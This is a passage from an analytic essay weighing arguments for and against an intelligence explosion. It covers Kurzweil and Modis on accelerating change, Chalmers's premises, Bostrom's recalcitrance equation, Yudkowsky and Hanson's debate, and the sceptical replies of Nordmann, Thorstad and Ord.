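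In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis fits both curves to 27 milestones and puts the halfway point at almost exactly 1990. On that reading, the fastest change in history is already behind us. To get this result, he assumes that the milestones are equally important and that each one adds more complexity the sooner the next follows.

The method is fragile whichever curve one prefers. If every milestone counts the same, the acceleration is only the shrinking of gaps between entries on a list, and people who make such lists tend to include more events from times they know well. The dates are also imprecise, since according to Modis they are generally averages of clustered events.

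Modis does at least propose a test in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He calculates that the exponential would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and reports that none appeared. The S-curve puts the next one at about 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone, and someone else might have included the smartphone or the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks.

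Modis (2012) makes a better argument, that the exponential implies more milestones in 2025 alone than in the entire twentieth century. Nothing like that happened, even though AI progressed rapidly that year. This is strong evidence against an exponential fitted to the milestones, but weaker evidence against Kurzweil's looser rule that progress doubles every decade. That rule gives 2025 about six years of progress at the rate of 2000, compared with 20 to 25 for the whole twentieth century.

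Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve, but argues in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004) that overall growth is a "cascade of S-curves", in which a new technology takes over as the old one flattens. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by then transistors were already established in portable radios. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, answers that growth is slow between one curve and the next.

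On computing, Kurzweil has the stronger argument in this exchange. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, he observes that you can't see on his chart where one type of hardware ends and the next begins. The trend continued even though he was wrong about which hardware would come next. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips in the 2010s, but the gains came largely from silicon chips that do many simple calculations in parallel.

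In other fields, the next curve may never come. The speed record for a crewed jet dates from 1976, and airlines retired their only successful supersonic airliner, Concorde, in 2003. In 2001 Kurzweil said that his law applied to "all of technology", but in the 2024 book he states it for information technologies. The narrower version fits the evidence better, but it leaves open which technologies count, and a forecaster who decides afterwards can always exclude the ones that stalled.

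### Have faster computers meant faster progress?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann denies that progress has sped up. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compares his own life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to computers and the contraceptive pill.

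Nordmann also chose his examples, so his argument has the same weakness as a list of milestones. But child mortality is a measurement, and it bears on what people usually mean by progress. A trillionfold improvement in computing could easily matter less to human life than clean water and vaccines did.

Kurzweil expected his law to affect the economy long before machines did their own research. In 2001 he predicted that the underlying rate of economic growth would keep doubling about every decade. He was discussing growth of 3.5 percent a year, so the rate should have reached about 14 percent by 2021. The US economy has instead averaged roughly 2 percent. The mismatch Hanson had pointed out, between much faster computers and steady economic growth, therefore lasted another two decades.

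Nordmann also objects to borrowing Moore's law for other fields. His example is brain implants, which let people send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute in 2006. Enthusiasts extrapolated to the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann thought this ignored the real limit, the great concentration needed to send each bit. The enthusiasts came closer than he expected. In 2023 two teams reported implants that decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The researchers got around the limit by decoding the brain's signals for speaking, so users no longer had to pick out letters one by one. Nordmann was right that extrapolating a trend doesn't remove an obstacle, but he was rash to assume that nobody would find a way past this one.

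### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed the step from hardware to software in a 2011 article written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They argued that human-level software requires a scientific understanding of how the mind works, and that such understanding doesn't grow exponentially. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated, an effect Allen called the complexity brake.

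Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because the genome has to specify it. He had written in his 2001 essay that the genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, which leaves about 100 million bytes for the initial design of the brain, then about the size of Microsoft Word. He concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns, and that researchers need to understand only those.

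This is a fair answer to the claim that every circuit in the brain needs its own theory. It doesn't show that the patterns are easy to find, because a short set of instructions can take a very long time to work out. The genome also operates inside a living cell that already contains the machinery to read it. Kurzweil himself says that a brain's complexity grows more than ten-millionfold as it interacts with the world.

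Allen has been right about neuroscience so far. As of late 2026, nobody has an effective model of the whole human brain. But the complexity brake applies to theories, and AI advanced mostly without one. Developers found that they could train neural networks on huge amounts of data without understanding how a brain works, or even how the trained network does. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says a key advantage of such networks is that they let you solve problems "without understanding them".

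Kurzweil also deserves some credit for anticipating roughly how developers now build language models. Brain scanning was his favourite route in 2001, but he also proposed training large neural networks to understand language and then having them read all of the world's literature.

### A record that is hard to score

In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie argued that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they are nearly impossible to falsify. For example, Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that people would wear them in their clothing. Taken literally, this was false. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over from desktop machines, that was already happening when he said it.

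Kurzweil scored 108 of his own predictions for 2009. He judged 89 entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct, meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 94.4 percent. Some of his scoring was generous. He had predicted that translation software would be commonly used in phone calls, and defended this by citing apps that appeared at the end of 2009. He counted eyeglass displays as a success because some existed, adding that he had never said they would be common.

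Kurzweil reasonably complained that the blogger Michael Anissimov had picked out seven predictions that looked wrong. Seven chosen failures out of 108 are weak evidence of Kurzweil's overall accuracy, but he can't settle the question by grading his own vague predictions either. Recurrent Ventures' *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* reports a later claim of 86 percent accuracy for a set of 147.

Rennie's charge doesn't apply to Kurzweil's numerical forecasts. His curve for the price of computing was testable, and actual prices didn't follow it. The 2029 date is testable too. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by then a machine will pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by exchanging text messages. The two men wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil says make the test much harder than most versions.

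Forecasts have moved much closer to that date than critics expected. Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence was around 2060. The consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was between the 2040s and the 2050s while he was drafting his book, but it had moved to 2029 by May 2022 and later got as early as 2026. He also recounts that Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, said in October 2014 that software able to describe the content of an image was at least two decades away, and that Google presented such a system the following month.

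Kurzweil held to 2029 for a quarter of a century while most experts thought it absurd, and with three years to go the date no longer looks too early. This is good evidence that he was right to take the growth of computing seriously when others didn't. It is weaker evidence for his calculation, in which a $1,000 computer would match the brain by 2023 and reverse engineering the brain would supply the software. Neither happened on time. AI companies made up for the missing computing power by spending billions of dollars on chips for data centres, which no one could have predicted from how much computing power $1,000 buys.

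## Chalmers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky: the argument set out premise by premise

Kurzweil's dates come from the price of computing, so even if they proved exact, they would lend little support to Good's idea that machines will design better machines. Good's argument still had a gap at the step he called unquestionable, from one improvement to an explosion of them. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, made the most careful attempt to close that gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He set the argument out in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

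### The premises and their exceptions

Chalmers sorts machines into three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument then has four steps, and Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each:

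1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He chose long periods to make the premises easier to accept, though he thought "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps. (In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.)

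This caution weakens the conclusion. If the step from AI+ to AI++ took forty years, Chalmers would be right, but years of progress would not have been compressed into months. In one of 26 commentaries on the paper, Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that IQ scores had been rising by three points a decade and culture was developing too, so people would eventually become far more intelligent without any AI. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that a gain of 90 IQ points in 300 years might take people to the level of AI+, but not as far above us as we are above mice. That is a fair answer, but it makes timing crucial, and the premises contain very little about timing.

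A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that could prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be nearly trivial. If machines turned out to be unable to design better ones, for example, that would make the argument wrong rather than count as a defeater.

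Resource shortages make this distinction hard to draw, as Chalmers admits in a footnote. If a shortage of chips or electricity counts as a defeater, his argument could be sound even if that shortage stopped the loop for good. He expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+, and thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People might decide against building such machines, or the machines might see that creating successors is against their own interests. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they thought the US government wouldn't impose one because a foreign power might then build the machines first.

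### Human level and slightly beyond

Chalmers's main argument for the first premise starts from the brain, which appears to be a machine in the sense that its parts obey natural laws. He expects people to become able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

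In 2012 Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a smaller role, partly because of an objection from Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman. They argued that intelligence might be an extremely rare accident, and that we would still find ourselves on a planet where it happened, because planets without intelligent life have no one to observe its absence.

The second premise needs what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obvious how people could improve it to get more intelligent children. Copying a brain has the same problem, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is more promising because, once a learning system works, engineers can improve the algorithm and train it further.

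Developers took the machine-learning route and have spent more than a decade improving their systems in this way, so both premises look more plausible now than they did in 2010. Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis is false, but he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes Chalmers's third premise instead.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the third premise with a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10 percent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

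Suppose people can build a machine that is $\delta$ times as intelligent as they are, with $\delta$ greater than 1. By the thesis, that machine can build one $\delta$ times as intelligent as itself, and so on. If human intelligence is $I_0$, then after $n$ generations

$$I_n \ge \delta^n I_0$$

With $\delta$ = 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, and Chalmers suggests that a multiple of about this size might count as superintelligence. So the thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, for about 49 generations in a row.

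The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the improvements might keep shrinking and approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this, because a machine counts as the next in the series only if it improves on its designer by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but a definition can't guarantee that the next machine will exist. In the worst case for Good's argument, where each gain is half the size of the last, Chalmers's series stops after the first machine.

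Chalmers also raises a problem of measurement. Suppose each machine scores twice as high as its designer on some scale of intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, the machines' scores rise by equal steps, so the percentage gain shrinks with every generation. The thesis is then true on one scale and false on the other, although the machines are the same. Chalmers responds by allowing only scales that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence. But our intuitions developed for comparing people with other people and with animals, and they give little guidance about what it would mean to be ten times as intelligent as Einstein.

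Chalmers therefore offers a version that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build systems that program better still. It also requires a link between that ability and something people care about, such as solving scientific problems. He calls the strength of such links an open question. An explosion in programming skill might do little for diplomacy, though a superb programmer might be able to build a system that was good at it.

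Neither version of the thesis specifies how long a generation takes. If each of the 49 generations took a year, the hundredfold increase would take 49 years. To get a faster result, Chalmers adds a separate assumption about hardware. He imagines designers who need two years of their own thinking time to build a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and an infinite number of them fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out an infinite number. The example also assumes that thinking is the only part of the work that takes time.

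### Turing and the average human

Chalmers considers three ways the thesis might fail. Humans might already be close to the greatest possible intelligence, which would be a surprising coincidence. We might be unable to build anything more intelligent than ourselves, though he thinks the case for the first two premises makes this unlikely. The third possibility, which he calls perhaps the most serious, is that returns might diminish, so that a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain and then to 2.5 percent.

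Chalmers answers that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a next gain well above 10 percent. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says the two differ only slightly in design ability, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad makes two objections. A single observation from one moment can't show that a high rate of return will last through many rounds of improvement. The observation also comes from early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so a sceptic can agree that returns were high in Turing's day.

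The other objection is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him, yet they could not have designed what he did. Chalmers could respond by talking only about design ability, but Thorstad thinks the example would then fail. It is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person. His record suggests that he was far better.

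I think the first objection is fatal to the example, and it would remain so with a better example from the same period.

 That leaves the thesis without evidence, though not refuted.

Chalmers wrote his reply to commentators a dozen years before Thorstad's paper, but parts of it bear on both objections. He conceded that he had no knockdown argument and that the success of his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. He also argued that more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods, so they wouldn't have to rely on diminishing gains from an old one, and that evolution is very unlikely to have come near the limits of what is possible. This is a good reason to think that intelligence well above ours is possible, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to reach.

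The reply is stronger where it does not rely on the thesis. Chalmers argues that even if machine intelligence stalled a little above the human level, faster and more numerous machines could still have much of the same effect. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years. Such a being would be far beyond us even if its individual ideas were no better than ours. But Chalmers gives no route to this speed-up of about 160 million times. The Manhattan Project also spent most of its money on plants for producing uranium and plutonium, and thinking faster would not have let anyone build those in a second.

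Chalmers also reports a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley. A superteacher is defined as one who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Almost nobody believes this, although the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the brain limits what any teacher can do. The two cases differ because AI designers can change the machine itself, but the parody still shows that the form of Good's argument doesn't establish its conclusion without evidence about how much each improvement contributes to the next.

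### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom tried to supply the missing rate in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he distinguishes three speeds at which human-level AI could become superintelligent. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Thorstad reports that Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely.

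Bostrom's equation for the speed is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where $I$ is the system's intelligence and $t$ is time. $O$ is optimization power, the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. $R$ is recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The equation is close to a definition, because some value of $R$ will fit any growth that happens. A prediction has to come from assumptions about how $O$ and $R$ change.

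In his worked example, Bostrom supposes that people have been improving a system with constant effort, $k$, and that its intelligence has doubled every 18 months. Constant effort produces constant percentage growth only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so he sets $R = 1/I$. This gives $dI/dt = kI$, and an 18-month doubling time makes $k = \ln 2/18$, or about 0.039 a month.

The machine then begins to contribute, in proportion to its intelligence. Let $I = 1$ at the point where it contributes as much as all the people do. Total effort is now $k$ from the people plus $kI$ from the machine, so

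$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{k + kI}{1/I} = kI(1+I)$$

Starting from $I = 1$, with $t$ in months, the solution is

$$I = \frac{2^{t/18}}{2 - 2^{t/18}}$$

The machine's intelligence doubles in about 7.5 months. It passes a thousand times its starting level about 19 hours before the 18-month mark, when the denominator reaches zero and the formula gives infinity.

The result depends almost entirely on recalcitrance. The table varies only recalcitrance and keeps everything else as in Bostrom's example, including the starting speed. The first row is his example, and he also notes that constant recalcitrance gives only exponential growth. The other rows are added for comparison.

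| As intelligence $I$ rises, recalcitrance | First doubling | A thousandfold increase | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as $1/I$ | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months | 18 months |
| Falls as $1/\sqrt{I}$ | 8.8 months | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years | Never |
| Rises as $\sqrt{I}$ | 12.7 months | 129 years | Never |
| Rises as $I$ | 15.4 months | About 2,100 years | Never |

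With constant recalcitrance, the equation becomes $dI/dt = k(1+I)$, and the doubling time soon settles at 18 months, the same as before the machine began to help. The first doublings in the table are also fairly close together. It would be hard to tell from the first year alone whether the next thousandfold increase would take months or millennia.

### Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect recalcitrance to be low, which Thorstad sorts into three groups. The first group contains plausible developments that Thorstad thinks Bostrom over-interprets. Engineers could quickly improve the first simulated brain, for instance by simplifying it. They could give a system more to read, such as the whole Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that these things may well happen but sees no reason to think the gains would continue all the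 way to superintelligence.

In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, a reader made a sharper version of this point by asking why anyone would have a human-level machine that could read extremely fast but hadn't already read most of the internet before reaching that level. Easy sources of improvement are likely to be used up early. This was a good prediction, since developers trained language models on much of the public internet long before the models could do research. But a one-off gain can still be very large, and a tenfold jump just above the human level would matter a great deal even if nothing followed it.

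Thorstad's second group contains restatements of the original hope. Bostrom suggests that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap, and that a system might suddenly progress much faster once its general reasoning was good enough for it to work on its own design. Both are possible, but the charge of handwaving fits Bostrom best here because Thorstad finds no evidence in the book that either is likely.

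Thorstad's last group of objections concerns the misreading of history. Bostrom defends the assumption that recalcitrance falls as $1/I$ by supposing that capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he considers roughly in line with Moore's law combined with better software. Thorstad rejects both the constant effort and the doubling of capacity. The research effort needed to double the capacity of chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

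The point about intelligence is more damaging than the point about effort. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed to add one more unit, and each doubling of a chip's transistor count adds more transistors than all the earlier doublings combined. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so 18 times the effort was adding about three million times as many transistors a year. If progress is measured in transistors, recalcitrance fell roughly as $1/I^{0.8}$, and Bostrom's equation would still reach infinity.

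Bostrom's example therefore still holds even though research takes more effort, provided that intelligence grows in step with transistors. Thorstad disputes this, arguing that exponential growth in hardware has brought linear gains in performance at best. If he is right, 18 times the effort produced the same yearly gain, so recalcitrance rose 18-fold. They reach opposite conclusions from the same progress in chips because Bostrom measures it in transistors and Thorstad in performance. This is the problem of scale that Chalmers had encountered.

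### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky had already argued that no single historical curve could settle the question of an intelligence explosion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treats it as a question about investment. The question is how much extra intelligence a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to get better algorithms or more computing power, and how soon it can reinvest that gain.

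He illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. Doubling took that long only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had given a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So two processes can have the same return per generation while one runs more than a thousand times faster because its generations are shorter.

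Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. If each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, the process fizzles out. If it leads to slightly more than one, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy. If it leads to well over one and the delays between improvements are short, there is an intelligence explosion. In that case, an AI would rewrite its own software or rent more hardware rather than wait for someone to build a chip factory.

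The historical evidence Yudkowsky collects is mixed. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only a linear gain in its rating, which supports the view that an intelligence explosion would fizzle. But better software has also produced large gains. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. At that gap, the stronger player would expect to win about 95 percent of the points. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no single law of returns, and that researchers should model the causes behind each curve instead of choosing a favourite curve.

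### What human evolution can tell us

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is the evolution of the human brain. He estimates that it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. Human brains are also only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the improvement didn't need a hundredfold increase in brain size.

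Natural selection did all this without foresight and without getting better at design. Yudkowsky considers a mind that designs its own improvements. If each improvement were as hard to make as it was for natural selection, each gain would speed up the next. He also expects improvements to be no harder for engineers, because they can plan ahead.

One objection is that competition among early humans may have put much more selection pressure on brains, which could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answers with population genetics. A mutation that improves its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction $s$ has a chance of about $2s$ of spreading through a population of $N$ individuals, and takes about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations to do so. For a 3 percent advantage in a population of 100,000, that is a 6 percent chance and 768 generations. If later improvements to the brain had brought only tiny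 advantages, most of them would have died out.

This argument establishes a minimum for reproductive advantage, not for intelligence. When people compete, being slightly cleverer than a rival can bring a large reward. Yudkowsky concedes that sexual selection could have this effect to some degree, if everyone prefers the mate who seems cleverest. Gains in intelligence could then have shrunk while the rewards for them stayed high.

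The evidence also ends at the human level, as Good's comparison with Newton did. Yudkowsky replies that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just above us, and that human minds are far from perfect. Most people, for example, can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. These points make a ceiling at the human level implausible, but they are much weaker evidence that returns stay high through many further rounds, and a gradual decline in returns would be enough to stop an explosion.

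### Hanson's case for shared progress

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated these questions on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson has predicted that an economy in which machines can replace skilled workers would double in size in somewhere between a month and a year, but he doubts that one AI project could race ahead of everyone else.

Hanson argues that progress normally comes from many small innovations, made in many places and widely shared. A firm or country that makes one advance depends on thousands that others have made, and its rivals soon copy the new one. By the same logic, an AI would get most of its improvements from the rest of the economy and only a tiny part from its work on itself. Hanson also expects successful AI systems to become more alike, which would make improvements easier to trade.

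Yudkowsky agrees that this explains why the leading country doesn't pull ever further ahead of the others. Around 2013, for example, China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3 percent, because China could cheaply import existing knowledge. But early humans did pull ever further ahead of chimpanzees, he argues, because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to another species. The disagreement depends partly on whether AI projects will be more like countries or species.

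Yudkowsky still thought a single project was more likely to take off, mostly because he expected the returns to be very large. If a lead of seven days is enough to reach superintelligence first, it hardly matters how well ideas spread. But he partly conceded Hanson's point, noting that chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared their code. Since then, several companies have built leading AI systems on broadly similar designs and often matched one another's advances within months. This fits Hanson's view better, although it doesn't show what would happen if one company's system could do most of its own research.

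Hanson's argument also does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Thousands of AI systems trading small improvements could make years of progress in months without any of them taking the lead. Whether they would depends on the total return to their research, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had measured.

Yudkowsky called this an open problem. He proposed that researchers write each position as a set of growth curves and discard those that conflict with the historical record. He expected the work to settle a few yes-or-no questions and didn't think it would produce a date. At the time, he and Shulman were trying to explain why their median estimates for the arrival of such AI differed by 45 years.

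## The sceptics: what is possible need not be feasible

Yudkowsky left the size of the returns to intelligence as an open problem. Sceptics think this concedes nearly everything, because an intelligence explosion depends on those returns. In its strongest form, their charge is that defenders of the Singularity show neither a feasible route to it nor a reason to think people will take that route. Sceptics say the defenders describe the outcome vividly, point out that physics doesn't forbid it, and then move straight to what the world should do about it.

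This is true of some defenders. Fisher and Severini report that Vinge, writing about the Singularity in 1983, said that nobody could yet predict the process leading to it and that this was "not important". It is less true of Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that current trends would have to continue and that superintelligence would have to be technologically feasible. He thought both conditions were likely to hold, but he treated feasibility as a separate question.

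### How an "if" disappears

Nordmann described how possible developments come to be treated as expected a year before he wrote about the Singularity. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement for a type of sentence that begins with a merely possible development and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. By the end of the sentence, the development seems inevitable.

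One of his examples is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if medicine could ever stop people ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. But people can easily shorten this to the accusation that anyone who doubts such research will succeed is complicit in murder, which ignores the question of whether the treatment can exist.

The same thing can happen with AI. Someone might argue that if a machine could redesign itself, its intelligence would explode, so we must decide now how to control it. A reader who starts debating how to control the machine has already accepted the explosion without seeing any evidence for it.

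Nordmann also objects to the unexamined assumption that people can build whatever is physically possible. For example, a table listing a sensible reply to every possible conversation would pass a Turing test. Such a table is logically possible, but even for short conversations it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Nordmann gives a newspaper article as an example of how weak the support for a forecast can be. It predicted that brain implants would be routine within 30 years, and said this was not far-fetched because it was the most conservative of several scenarios. So the evidence for the forecast was that other people had made wilder ones. In his 2008 article, Nordmann suggested that experts let such forecasts go unchallenged because, although they are strict about claims in their own field, they have to take claims from other fields on trust in large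 collaborations.

Nordmann's criticism of Bostrom is less convincing. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rested on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accuses him of reversing the burden of proof, as creationists do when they demand absolute proof of evolution, and of treating two uncertain outcomes as equally probable. But Bostrom only asked readers to consider the possibility. Anyone confident that human-level AI will or won't arrive by 2050 bears the burden of proof. With 24 years to go, human-level AI by 2050 is now a fairly conventional forecast.

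Nordmann does offer a useful standard in how people dealt with global warming. They first checked whether the trend was real, and only then looked for ways to slow it. The forecast didn't depend on anyone inventing something new. The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald proposes a gentler rule, under which speculation has a place in thinking about future technology as long as its standing as knowledge is clear. This seems right. Someone can reason at length about what an intelligence explosion would do, provided that the conclusion remains conditional on one happening.

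### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad makes a similar demand about growth. He doesn't say that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. He asks for evidence that would take the claims "from bare possibility to scientific plausibility", a phrase he uses about Bostrom's suggestion that a single software insight might produce superintelligence. He gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow fast enough for long enough:

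1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Growth runs into physical constraints, such as energy supply and the size of atoms.
5. Intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power and other inputs behind it.

The points about ideas, bottlenecks and physical constraints are claims about how research and industry work, and researchers can test them by measurement. The demand for extraordinary evidence is about the standard of proof.

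Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before we look at the evidence for it. The less probable a claim is at the start, the more evidence it needs. Suppose a piece of evidence is 20 times as likely to turn up if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. That evidence raises a hypothesis with an initial probability of 1 in 10 to 69 percent, but raises one that started at 1 in 1,000 to only 2 percent. Two people who start with different probabilities can therefore agree about all the evidence and still reach opposite conclusions.

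So the conclusion depends on the starting probability, and that depends on what we compare an intelligence explosion with. Thorstad compares it with other periods of very rapid growth that eventually slowed, such as that of the world's population. Fisher and Severini describe an older prediction that failed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended the pattern of doubling in coal extraction to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

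But a defender can compare the explosion to human population growth instead. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years, the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size. On that timescale, faster-than-exponential growth is a large part of human history. Neither comparison is obviously the right one, since none of the earlier cases involved researchers that people could manufacture. Thorstad's first reason therefore adds little evidence. He can fairly make this demand of Good, who called the explosion unquestionable, but the case for a low starting probability has to rest on his other four reasons.

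The demand is stronger because the predicted growth has to continue for so long. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings in a row. If each doubling had a 90 percent chance of following the last at the required speed, the chance of getting all ten would be about 35 percent, compared with 73 percent for the three doublings in an eightfold increase.

### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

Thorstad's fifth reason would be the most damaging if it were correct. AI developers can buy more computing power, but if that hardly improves ability, even exponential growth in computing would produce only slow progress. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad concludes that the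 same is true of almost any measure of performance.

The philosopher Toby Ord shows what is wrong with the chess evidence. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), chess ratings, known as Elo ratings, are logarithms of a more basic quantity. Each player has a strength $s$, and the odds that player A beats player B are simply $s_A / s_B$. The rating is then

$$R = 400 \log_{10} s + \text{constant}$$

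so every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains the same number of points each year is improving linearly in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent are growing exponentially. The 502 points between Deep Blue and Deep Rybka 3, for example, amount to an 18-fold improvement in the odds.

The table shows what happens when computing power doubles ten times, a 1,024-fold increase. The points gained per doubling are illustrative.

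| Points gained per doubling | Total gain in rating | Improvement in the odds against a fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 600 | About 32-fold |
| 120 | 1,200 | About 1,000-fold |
| 180 | 1,800 | About 32,000-fold |

In every row, progress is linear in rating and exponential in odds, so the statement that exponential growth in computing produces "at best" linear gains is true only for ratings. Part of Thorstad's claim can still hold when ability is measured by odds, since ability rises much more slowly than computing power in the first row, although it rises faster in the last. The two grow at the same rate when each doubling of computing power adds about 120 rating points.

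Other measures have the opposite problem: they can understate progress. A weather forecast that is right 90 percent of the time can't become twice as accurate, so its score must level off however good the forecasters become. If a system's success rate rises from 90 percent to 99 and then 99.9, its score barely moves, but the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Thorstad's other example, scaling laws, has the same weakness. These laws describe how a language model's prediction error falls as developers add data and computing power. The error falls slowly, but nobody knows how much each reduction adds to the model's ability.

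Walsh, an AI researcher and a sceptic, deals with the problem of scale by assuming that some "appropriate and reasonable" scale exists. Ord shows that we don't need that assumption to decide whether a model has a mathematical singularity. If a quantity grows without bound before some finite date, so does its logarithm, so the answer is the same whichever we use. This fails for a score with a ceiling, such as a success rate, which only reaches 100 percent when the time between failures can go to infinity.

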